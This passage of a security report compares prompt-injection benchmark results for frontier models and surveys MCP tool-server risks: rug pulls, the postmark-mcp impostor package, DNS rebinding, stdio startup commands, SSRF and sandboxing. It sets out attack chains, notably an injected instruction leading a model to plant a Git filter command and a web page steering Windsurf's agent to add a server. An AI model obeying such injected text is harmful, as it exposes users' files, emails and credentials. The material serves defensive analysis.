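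Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection before its release and reported the results in the model's system card, where a developer describes a model's safety tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the comparison with other models. Gray Swan has since launched its own public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results.

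| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 2.5% |
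| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Late 2026 | 94.3% |

The two Gemini models had the lowest rates in the tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gray Swan has moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the late 2026 figures may come from a different set of attacks than the July ones. The difference between 2.0% and 2.3% therefore means very little, but the difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large for a change of attacks to explain. A company that hosts its own open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) should take that larger difference seriously.

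Gray Swan collects its attacks through public contests, in which people adapt their attempts to the models they face. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers on a paper based on one such contest. But unless Gray Swan also revises the attacks for each new model, the benchmark tests that model less severely than a determined attacker would.

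A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but sending a support ticket is free. If the benchmark rate held in practice, an attacker who filed one ticket at each of 1,000 companies using Opus 5 would succeed at about two of them.

Anthropic also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. If it did the same for Opus 5, this is a strong result for browsing. It doesn't show that Opus 5 is safe with other tools, since it failed some of Gray Swan's tests.

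*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for one of its newer models. The score implies that 2.87% of attacks succeeded, which is more than ten times the rate for Opus 5 if it covers a single attempt, but close to the best results in the table if it allows for many. We can't tell from the headline score how many attempts were allowed or whether the attacker could adapt.

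Two security companies report much worse results on tasks that resemble office work. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), produced for the company Alice, tested eight models in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of the scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and generates its attacks from methods the company has found in real use. PromptArmor claims that these attacks succeed against models from every provider, and that FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which doesn't fit with Gray Swan's 2.5%.

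Neither company says in its headline result how many attempts were made or whether the attacker could adapt to a model's responses, and both benefit commercially from alarming figures. Still, their tasks resemble the company assistant's work more closely than a short test does. A low rate on Gray Swan's benchmark may not carry over to a long task with many documents.

### Why developers' figures are hard to compare

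Even for a single model, the published attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

These figures can't be calculated from one another. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ. That gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100 attempts, where the measured rate was 63%. The gap suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. A developer that publishes only the one-attempt rate therefore leaves out how well the model withstands a persistent attacker.

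In Anthropic's own browser test of Opus 4.5, which also allowed 100 attempts, 1.4% of all attacks succeeded, whereas Gray Swan's 63% was the share of cases in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded. The browser test also used different attacks and included new safeguards around the model. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took a range of figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card of February 2026:

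| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | On | 57.1% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would think the problem was solved. No row describes an assistant that reads support tickets over MCP, so a company has to judge which setting is closest to its own.

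Developers also choose different tests. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026, and the documents differ too much for a reader to rank the developers. Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google split its reporting between a model card and a separate safety report, and Meta published no equivalent card for its open-weight Llama models.

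Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because developers can train against attacks they already know. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with predefined, non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, attackers got all 50 agents they tried to break their rules, though only about one chat in 25 produced a violation.

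OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score too high on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much more. OpenAI responded by training a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks through self-play. This should give OpenAI a harder test, but outsiders can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with other developers' models unless those developers submit them to the same attacker.

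## Is the server running today the one that was approved?

When an employee approves an MCP server, the host usually stores only what it needs to reconnect. For the repository server this is a command that starts a program, and for the ticket server it is a web address. *MCP-38* points out that trust in MCP depends only on this path or address, because the protocol doesn't require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or contents. The program or service can change the next day, and the host will connect as before.

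A harmful change to a server after approval is called a rug pull. Users approve a server only once because servers change often, mostly for good reasons, and an employee who had to review every bug fix would soon stop reading. But a review covers the server only as it was at the time. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that they fetched fresh tool descriptions at moments such as a restart, and that none of them checked the new text.

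### What can change

| Change | In the company example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The currency converter's description gains an instruction to copy emails to its author | The server's name and address |
| Package | Someone steals a maintainer's password and publishes a harmful release of the repository server | The package name, and perhaps every tool description |
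| Remote service | An intruder alters the code on the ticketing vendor's machines | The address and the tool descriptions |
| Owner of the name | The repository server's maintainer deletes a GitHub account and a stranger registers it | The link that users and directories hold |
| Lookalike name | An employee with a new laptop installs `repo-tools-mcp-server` instead of `repo-tools-mcp` | Nothing, since this was always a different server |

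Users can install a changed package without deciding to. They often start local servers with `npx`, which downloads and runs packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Li and Gao note that with the `latest` tag, the command fetches the newest release every time it runs. If an attacker published a release overnight, it would run on the employee's laptop in the morning.

Someone else can take over a GitHub account name because GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. In mid-2025, Li and Gao followed the links in four server directories and found 1,379 dead ones, of which 212 pointed to accounts that anyone could re-register. An attacker could re-register one of these accounts and recreate the missing repository, which the directory would then show under the original entry. Li and Gao also found 304 renamed accounts whose old names were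 available. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but stops if someone claims the old name and recreates the repository. These figures count possible takeovers rather than actual ones.

An attacker can alter a genuine server more directly by using its owner's leaked credentials. Among 5,659 configuration examples on the directory mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens that server owners had pasted in by mistake. Five still worked and could have given an attacker this access. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

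Web addresses are unstable too. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of the confirmed internet-facing MCP servers in its study were gone when researchers measured again about 72 hours later. Many may have been short-lived tests, but if an owner abandons a domain name that hosts are still configured to use, a stranger can buy it and receive the hosts' requests.

Lookalikes benefit from loose naming habits. Developers add "mcp" or "mcp-server" before or after a product's name as they like. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most are probably honest connectors to the same product, but users can learn little from the name about who wrote the package.

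A host can run a tool from the wrong server even when the user has approved both servers. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor ran the one that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known case combined a lookalike name with a changed package. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address belonging to the package's author.

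Postmark gave the same account of the version and the hidden copies, and said it had neither written nor authorised the package. Koi found that the author had taken code from Postmark's genuine server on GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The package was therefore an impostor from the start and became a rug pull with version 1.0.16.

Koi roughly estimated that the package exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It took the package's 1,500 or so weekly downloads, assumed that a fifth represented organisations actively using it, and guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The author later deleted the package from npm, but it remained on machines where it was already installed. Postmark advised users to uninstall it, check their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

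Unlike tool poisoning, this attack didn't need to influence the model. Even if an assistant wrote the right email to the right customer and called the right tool, the package's code would add the extra recipient afterwards.

### The census of September 2026

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change in the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. It used an August 2026 snapshot of all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the earliest from September 2025.

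Only 8,900 servers had published more than one version. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of these servers on the three things the registry tracks: the server's description, the packages it uses, and the addresses of its remote services. The paper reports 37,160 comparisons, but its totals imply 50,963 consecutive pairs, and it doesn't explain the difference.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
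|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change "silent" when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and found at least one in 40.6% of these servers. The term sounds more alarming than the evidence warrants, because every rewritten description counts as silent, even if the developer only corrected a typo. About nine in ten servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. Each change came with a new version record, so anyone who compared the records could see it.

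These descriptions are also different from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, so the census can't show how often they change. Kraishan considers this the registry's most consequential weakness, because a server can change what its tools do without leaving a trace there.

The census identified no harmful changes, but Kraishan neither ran the servers nor contacted their addresses, and so could not test whether a change was malicious. Kraishan treats the 370 servers that moved to a different hostname as the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but assumes that most were routine migrations. The registry's data doesn't show whether a server moved because a company changed cloud provider or because an attacker took over the company's account.

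Kraishan also argues that when a server moves, an installed client's traffic goes to the new address without warning. This is true only if the client looks the server up in the registry again. A host that saved the old address will keep using it, which protects the user from a hijacked registry entry but not from a stranger who acquires the old address.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review is out of date on the day of installation. That applies only to someone who installs a server on the day it first appears. Many first-day changes are probably corrections to a faulty entry, and an employee who installed such a server a month later would have reviewed the corrected version.

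Among the 6,699 multi-version servers whose source code Kraishan could scan, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in their code. Kraishan suspects that both reflect careless development. If so, frequent changes are an easy-to-check warning sign even when the changes themselves are harmless. A server's number of GitHub stars, which users often take as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

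### What scans of server code miss and overcount

The same paper shows that raw scan results can overstate how many servers have weaknesses. Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 suspicious patterns and flagged 11.1% of the servers for a high-severity weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% correct. For command injection, where outside input can end up running as a system command, only seven of 42 findings were correct. After adjusting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the servers have a high-severity weakness.

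The scanner found no tool poisoning, so Kraishan calculates that at most 0.03% of servers contain the obvious kind. That limit is too low because the scanner could check only the tool descriptions it extracted, which came from 4,238 code repositories. With that number as the base, the same formula gives about 0.09%. The scanner could also miss poisoned text that is disguised or that a remote server sends but does not keep in its public code.

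Two earlier studies also counted unsafe servers, but their figures are based on fewer servers than the headline numbers suggest. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, report that 7.2% of servers contain general vulnerabilities and 5.5% show tool poisoning. They collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 from a list kept by Anthropic and a search of GitHub, then dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. SonarQube, a general code scanner, found vulnerabilities in 42 of those, and half of the 42 exposed credentials such as API keys.

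The 5.5% comes from an even smaller sample. Hasan and colleagues ran mcp-scan, Invariant Labs' scanner for MCP servers, on a random sample of 83 servers. The scan worked on 73, so 5.5% is four servers. With so few servers, the share that the scanner would flag among all 583 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The researchers call these cases "potential" tool poisoning, so they may not all be attacks.

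Li and Gao's figure of 833 vulnerable servers comes from a study of 67,057 entries in six registries. They scanned code from only four of the registries and could extract tools from about 31,000 entries, so the share found vulnerable is 2.7% of the entries they could examine rather than 1.2% of the total. The figure is the sum of the four registries' separate counts, so a server listed in two of them may be counted twice. Li and Gao checked 41 flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms.

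They also flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions. Most were demonstrations that researchers or teachers had published to explain the attack. Five others had descriptions containing instructions to call a second tool, apparently without harmful intent. One email tool's description, for instance, included an instruction to mark messages as handled. The four servers in Hasan and colleagues' sample could include similar cases, so the 5.5% is weak evidence of deliberate attacks.

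A scanner that reads only tool descriptions also misses dangers elsewhere in a server. Hasan and colleagues noticed that an Apple Notes server required access to the laptop's whole disk and that a game engine server approved some of its own sensitive actions, but the scanner flagged neither. A scan of public code can't confirm what a vendor runs on its own machines, and any scan is out of date once the next release appears.

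Registry listings also don't show which servers people use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 valid projects in six marketplaces and classed more than half of them as low-value or abandoned. A percentage of all listed servers gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server that thousands of companies rely on. The three studies also used different scanners on different groups of servers, so their percentages don't show whether MCP servers became safer between 2025 and 2026.

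### What each defence proves

A company can pin a version by specifying an exact release, such as `repo-tools-mcp@1.4.2`, instead of `latest`. Because npm doesn't let anyone reuse a version number, the laptop then gets the same package every time. The packages it depends on may still change unless the company also uses a lock file, which records their exact versions and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text, and changing even one character produces a different one.

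Pinning proves that a package has not changed, not that it is safe. It would have protected users who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, but those who first installed and pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the version with the hidden copying. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone reviews and adopts the new release.

Hashing tool definitions applies the same idea to the text that reaches the model. At approval, the host arranges each tool's name, description and input schema in a fixed order, computes a hash and stores it. Each time it fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash. If the hash has changed, the host blocks the tool and shows the employee both versions. The hash has to cover the whole schema because parameter descriptions can also carry arbitrary text, as *MCP-38* notes.

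This would catch the currency converter's new instruction, but it probably wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, where the harmful line was in the code that sent the email. It also can't prevent a remote server from changing what it does. Suppose the company approved the ticket server's `search_tickets` tool in March, and by October an intruder at the ticketing vendor has altered the code to send a copy of every search to an outside machine. The description hasn't changed, so the hash matches, the host allows the call, and the intruder receives the customer's name. The company still depends on the vendor to protect the service.

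A signature lets the host check who issued a tool definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in 2025. Under ETDI, a provider gives each tool definition a fixed version and signs it with a private key. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, and asks the user to approve the tool again if its version or the permissions it requests have changed. An outsider without the private key can't alter the definition or issue a new one in the provider's name.

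A dishonest provider can still produce a valid signature. The currency converter's author can sign a poisoned description, and the host will correctly confirm who signed it. Similarly, postmark-mcp's author could have signed that package's definitions. The host would have detected the impostor only if it already had Postmark's key on record.

The official registry's namespace checks help with that problem by linking a server's name to an account or domain. To publish under `io.github.alice`, a developer must log in to GitHub as Alice. Publishing under `com.example` requires proof of control over example.com, such as a DNS record. The registry also checks that a listed package includes the name of its registry entry, which prevents a stranger from claiming someone else's package.

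These checks would have stopped the author of postmark-mcp from using a name based on Postmark's domain. But users installed the package from npm, where anyone can take an unclaimed plain name. Namespace checks also can't distinguish an old owner from a new one, so a stranger who acquires Alice's abandoned account name can pass the same login check.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader identity system for users, agents and servers. Its registry would admit only verified components, and both sides would have to prove their identity before connecting. This would make it easier to trace a harmful server to its provider, but a verified provider can still publish harmful code.

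An allowlist is meant to limit employees to servers that the company has reviewed, but an entry with only a package name also permits every later release, whoever publishes it. The company can prevent this by fixing the publisher, version and hash in each entry, and will then need a way to approve changes. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep a versioned record of tool definitions, publish the differences between versions in a form that clients can read, and require fresh consent when a remote service moves to a different hostname. Until the registry does this, a client can remember the hostname and package hashes from its first connection and warn the user if they change, though this doesn't help if the first connection was to an impostor.

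### Cached tool lists

Since July 2026, a server can state how long a client may keep a copy of its tool list. If the ticket server sets one hour and the host fetches the list at 9:00, a description changed at 9:05 may not reach the model until 10:00. This delays both poisoned descriptions and corrections. The time limit applies only to the list, so the code behind a remote tool can still change at any moment.

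The server chooses this period, so a hostile server can exploit it. The currency converter could send a poisoned list with a lifetime of a week and then publish a clean version. A scanner that checked the server the next day would find nothing wrong, while the company assistant kept using the poisoned copy. The server could instead set a very short lifetime and change its description between tasks. MCP has a message for announcing that a server's tools have changed, but a hostile server can choose not to send it.

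The host can set its own maximum for how long it keeps a copy, shorter than the full period, and fetch the list again before a sensitive action, such as sending a customer's data to an outside address. It should also hash the list it is using, because a scanner may have received a different one. When a copy expires, the host has to compare the new list with the approved version before showing it to the model, since a cache lifetime only determines when the next list arrives.

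## What can a tool server do to the machine and network around it?

Checking a server's tool list doesn't limit what the server's program can do. The repository server runs under the employee's own account, so unless something confines it, it can read saved passwords, install software and contact other machines on the office network. Most of the flaws at this boundary are types that programmers knew about long before language models, but MCP gives attackers new ways to reach them.

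### Three routes into the laptop

Model Context Protocol describes three ways to compromise a machine through a local server in its security guidance.

The host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, such as `npx repo-tools-mcp`. An attacker who can change that command can make the host run any other program. Some hosts add the command to their configuration when the user clicks a link. The guidance requires these hosts to show the complete command, warn that it will run code and wait for approval. But the command contains only the package's name, so the employee still can't see what the package does.

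A harmful package runs hostile code behind a command the employee expects, as `postmark-mcp` did. That package only copied emails, but the same access would have let it read any file its user could open.

*An exposed local port.* Some local servers accept HTTP requests on a port of the laptop instead of using stdio. Their developers may leave out a login because they assume only programs on the same laptop can connect, but an attacker can use DNS rebinding to reach the server through a web page. The employee opens the page, which loads a script from the attacker's domain. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, the address every machine uses for itself. When the script next contacts its own domain, the request goes to the local server. Browsers stop a page from reading another site's replies, but they recognise a site by its name, which hasn't changed, so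 the script can call the server's tools and read the results.

A server that uses stdio has no port to attack. For a server that needs HTTP, the guidance recommends requiring an access token or using a Unix domain socket, a local connection point that a web page can't address. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes a related flaw (CVE-2025-65719) in `kubectl-mcp-server`, which lets agents manage clusters of machines. A crafted web page could use the flaw to run code on a user's computer. A server that listens on every network connection is exposed even without DNS rebinding, because others on the office network can contact it directly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists network binding and isolation failures as a separate category of threat.

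### The dispute over stdio

On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which called the way MCP starts local servers a critical, systemic vulnerability. The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that let users add an MCP server by entering its startup command. The researchers found that any command entered there ran on the machine hosting the agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They traced the behaviour to MCP's official development kits.

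A kit first starts the command as a process and then tries to exchange MCP messages with it. If the program isn't an MCP server, the exchange fails and the kit returns an error, but by then the command has already run.

This is harmless if the developer has written a fixed, trustworthy command into the application. OX Security's technical account calls that the intended use, and calls passing a user's input to the function "bad practice". Cantina likewise locates the danger in products that let a model, a user or a writable configuration file influence the command. OX Security demonstrated several such products:

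| Product | How an outsider could influence the startup command |
|---|---|
| Langflow, an agent-building tool | Anyone could obtain a session token without logging in and then add a local server |
| Letta, an agent platform | The web page offered only remote servers, but a logged-in user could alter the request to add a local one |
| Flowise, an agent-building tool | It allowed only certain commands, but one of them, `npx`, could run others |
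| Windsurf, a code editor | Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to add a server to the editor's configuration |

The researchers also report running commands on six live platforms, which is good evidence that these products were unsafe. The company announces ten CVEs on its page, though one number appears twice in the list.

The estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is much weaker. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the researchers extrapolated it from about 7,000 servers they found on public addresses with stdio active. But a server can use stdio without letting a stranger choose its startup command. If the 7,000 include many such servers, the larger estimate is too high. OX Security also cites 150 million downloads, but that figure doesn't measure how many machines are vulnerable.

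Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". Its fuller replies are public only through OX Security. In one, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic described the design as a secure default. In another, quoted by ITPro, it said the report did not describe a valid vulnerability because the user must give permission "for the file change".

That second reply concerns edits to a configuration file, as in the Windsurf attack. It doesn't apply to the Langflow or Letta cases, where the attacker enters the command and no other user has to approve anything. Even for Windsurf, OX Security says the editor changed the file without showing the edit and ran the new entry with no further action from the user. Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI required some interaction.

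VentureBeat sets out a better argument for Anthropic's position. Someone who can edit the configuration file already has the authority to start programs on that machine, and starting programs is the purpose of the stdio transport. Restricting which commands the transport can run would either break that function or move the harmful code into a permitted program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly notes that a malicious local server can already run arbitrary code, and it states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to enforce those limits themselves.

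Flowise's experience supports both sides. OX Security treats it as proof that product developers can't reliably filter commands. But OX also proposes a list of permitted commands in the official kits, which could fail in the same way if it allowed `npx`. Another of its proposals, to start only servers declared in advance in a manifest, would suit a web product with a fixed choice of servers better than a desktop host whose users keep adding new ones. A third would make developers set a flag before they use commands that can change. The flag wouldn't block an attack, but it would alert developers who had overlooked the danger.

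OX Security is right that the kits make a serious mistake easy, but not every application built with them contains it. Product developers can stop strangers from setting the command, and editor makers can show users the exact command before a new entry runs, but each fix protects only the product it is made for. VentureBeat reported that LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng had shipped fixes by 1 May 2026, while fixes for Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat remained unconfirmed.

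The MCP project decides whether to change the kits' defaults. Anthropic had already handed over the project when OX Security contacted it. The only change made in response is a warning in the security policy to use stdio adapters with caution. Directories can also review the servers they list. Nine of the 11 that OX Security tested accepted its harmless trial server, but SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's own installation withstood the test.

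### When injected text reaches an ordinary bug

An attacker may be able to exploit a bug in an honest local server without any access to the laptop. Anthropic's reference Git server, `mcp-server-git`, was meant to show developers how to give agents access to code repositories. Techzine describes three flaws that the security company Cyata found in it:

- The tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the machine (CVE-2025-68143).
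- A faulty check let callers reach repositories outside the permitted ones (CVE-2025-68145).
- The tool for comparing versions passed its input to the Git program unchecked, so a caller could add command options (CVE-2025-68144).

An indirect prompt injection in a project description or bug report could make the caller, normally the user's own assistant, pass harmful arguments to a tool. An attacker who combined the flaws could read, delete or overwrite files.

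The danger was greater if the user had also connected the reference Filesystem server. Git can run a program, called a filter, when it stores or restores a file, and a repository's configuration can specify which program. An attacker could therefore use an injected instruction to run a command even if neither server had a tool for running commands. The instruction would have the model create a repository, write a filter command into the repository's configuration through the Filesystem server, and then perform an ordinary Git operation that runs the command.

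Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic patched them on 17 December, partly by removing the tool for creating repositories. Model Context Protocol describes its reference servers as teaching examples, unsuitable for production use. But developers copy teaching examples, so some may have reproduced the flaws in their own servers.

### When a server attacks its client

The `mcp-remote` flaw, CVE-2025-6514, could be exploited without involving a language model. `mcp-remote` runs on the user's machine and connects a host that supports only local servers to a remote server. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client the address of the login page, which the client opens in a browser.

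According to MCPowered's *MCP security best practices*, versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system's shell, a program that interprets text as commands. A hostile server could hide a command in the address, and the shell would run it on the user's machine. CloudSEK rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and says the affected program has been downloaded nearly half a million times.

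The attack happened during login, before the host had received any tool descriptions, so neither a description scanner nor a model trained to resist injections could have stopped it. The client has to be fixed instead. The Model Context Protocol now forbids clients from opening login addresses through a shell and requires them to reject any login address that isn't a web address.

That second rule also blocks addresses that contain JavaScript. A carelessly written web-based host might run the JavaScript inside its own page, where it could steal the credential the host uses to control a local proxy, a helper program that starts stdio servers. With that credential, the attacker could make the proxy start any program on the machine.

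### SSRF in both directions

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a program send network requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Because the requests come from inside the network of the program's operator, they can reach services that a firewall hides from the internet. In MCP, either the client or the server can be made to send these requests.

A hostile server can attack the client during login discovery, the exchange in which a client finds out where to log in. Suppose the company runs its assistant on a cloud machine and connects it to the currency converter:

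1. The client contacts the converter without a token. The converter replies that a login is required and gives the address of a document about it.
2. The client fetches the document, which lists the addresses of one or more authorization servers, the services that issue tokens.
3. The client fetches a description of the authorization server, which contains further addresses for logging in and collecting a token.

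The converter can put an internal address in its first reply, or in the later documents if it controls those too. The address might belong to an administration page or to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs on that machine. Sometimes the attacker can't see the internal service's response and learns only from errors or delays whether the service exists. But the client may reveal more in an error message, and if the converter gives an internal address as the token address, the client's request can change data on the internal service.

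*MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, by the security tester Belt, describes the attack that uses the server's first reply. Belt's summary of this work, *MCP Security Research*, lists the Python and TypeScript development kits, Claude Desktop and Claude Code as affected, and says Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. The list of affected products relies on Belt's own account.

An agent can also give the server a harmful address. Suppose the ticket server has a tool for downloading attachments from links. A customer writes a ticket that leads the assistant to request an attachment from an address inside the vendor's network. If the tool doesn't check the address, the vendor's server fetches an internal page and returns it to the assistant. This exposes the vendor's data, though the company's laptop may be unharmed. The attacker may not need an agent at all. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*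 points out that an MCP server is a web interface that accepts requests from any client able to send them.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported flaws of this second kind to several organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, gives these details:

| Organisation | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | MCP Toolbox for Databases neither restricted redirects nor checked destination addresses | A GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-14540, which credits Mohiuddin |
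| JPMorgan Chase | One document-fetching tool accepted any address, though a similar tool checked a list of permitted domains | Mohiuddin's account |
| Weaviate, a database company | It restricted a module's destinations to Google's services after his report | Mohiuddin's account |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Its open-data server fetched addresses supplied to it | Mohiuddin's account |
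| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | It fixed the same type of flaw | Mohiuddin's account |
| Five US federal servers, one for veterans' claims | Findings remain open | Mohiuddin's account |

The Google flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity rating of 8.0. A specially written path could redirect the server's request to an internal or external address. Google's fix adds lists of permitted and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding.

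Mohiuddin predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, and he sees the later reports as confirmation that the problem is structural. The cases suggest that the mistake isn't confined to one company's code, but estimating how common it is would require knowing how many servers he tested. The cases also don't show that MCP causes the mistake, since ordinary web services have SSRF flaws too. JPMorgan's case fits a simpler explanation than a structural problem. By Mohiuddin's account, the bank adapted an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by a caller, so the risk came from the bank's changes.

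### Confining the server

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and the limits are enforced outside the program's own code. The company could run the repository server in a container that has access to the source-code folder but not to the employee's home directory or the network. If someone then stole a maintainer's password, the source code would be at risk, but the employee's SSH key would not. The sandbox has to cover the startup command, because a harmful command runs before the host can check whether it has started a real MCP server.

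The limits have to come from outside the server because the server's own checks can be faulty. `mcp-server-git` had a setting that restricted it to certain repositories, but a bug let callers bypass it. A container that held only those repositories would have kept the rest of the disk out of reach. A list of permitted startup commands is no substitute for a container because, as llmist's *MCP Security* says of its own list, it doesn't sandbox the program that a permitted command starts.

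A sandboxed server can still misuse the access it needs for its job. If the repository server may edit the source code, an attacker who controls it can damage or alter that code. Broad permissions weaken the protection further, and a flaw in the sandbox software may let a program escape. Cutting off the server's network access doesn't fully prevent data theft, because the server can return a secret to the model with an instruction to pass it on, and the model may then send the secret out through the ticket server.

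A remote server runs on its vendor's machines, so the company can't sandbox it. The company can still confine the client that connects to it, and the vendor can confine the server.

Servers and clients that need the internet can connect through an egress proxy, a checkpoint for outgoing network traffic. The Model Context Protocol recommends one that blocks internal destinations for clients that run on servers. The ticketing vendor could protect its attachment tool the same way. The operator also has to block direct connections, or a compromised program can bypass the proxy.

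An egress proxy can't stop a tool server from misusing a destination it is allowed to contact. If `postmark-mcp` had been able to contact only Postmark, the hidden copies would probably still have gone out, because Postmark itself sent the emails. To stop the theft, the proxy would have had to check the emails' recipients as well as the request's destination.

Address checks inside the client or server provide another layer, but several details can defeat them:

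- **Unusual notation.** The same internal address can be written in several number formats, and a homemade check may recognise only one. Developers should use a well-tested library.
- **Redirects.** A harmless public address can redirect the program to an internal one. The program has to check every destination along the way, or refuse redirects.
- **Changing DNS records.** A domain can point to a public address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. The program should connect to the exact address it has just checked, without looking up the domain again.

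Under the guidance, clients should also require encrypted connections for login discovery, which prevents them from reaching internal services that support only plain HTTP. But most of these protections are recommendations rather than requirements, partly because networks differ. For example, a company may run its login service on a private address, and blocking every private address would lock its employees out. An exception for that service should cover only its address and port, because allowing the whole internal network would defeat the check.

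## Whose authority does a tool call carry?

The company assistant has no account of its own with the ticketing vendor. It searches tickets with permission the employee gave it, and the ticket server has to check that permission on every call. For remote servers, MCP handles this permission with OAuth, a web standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without giving it their password.

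### The parts of OAuth

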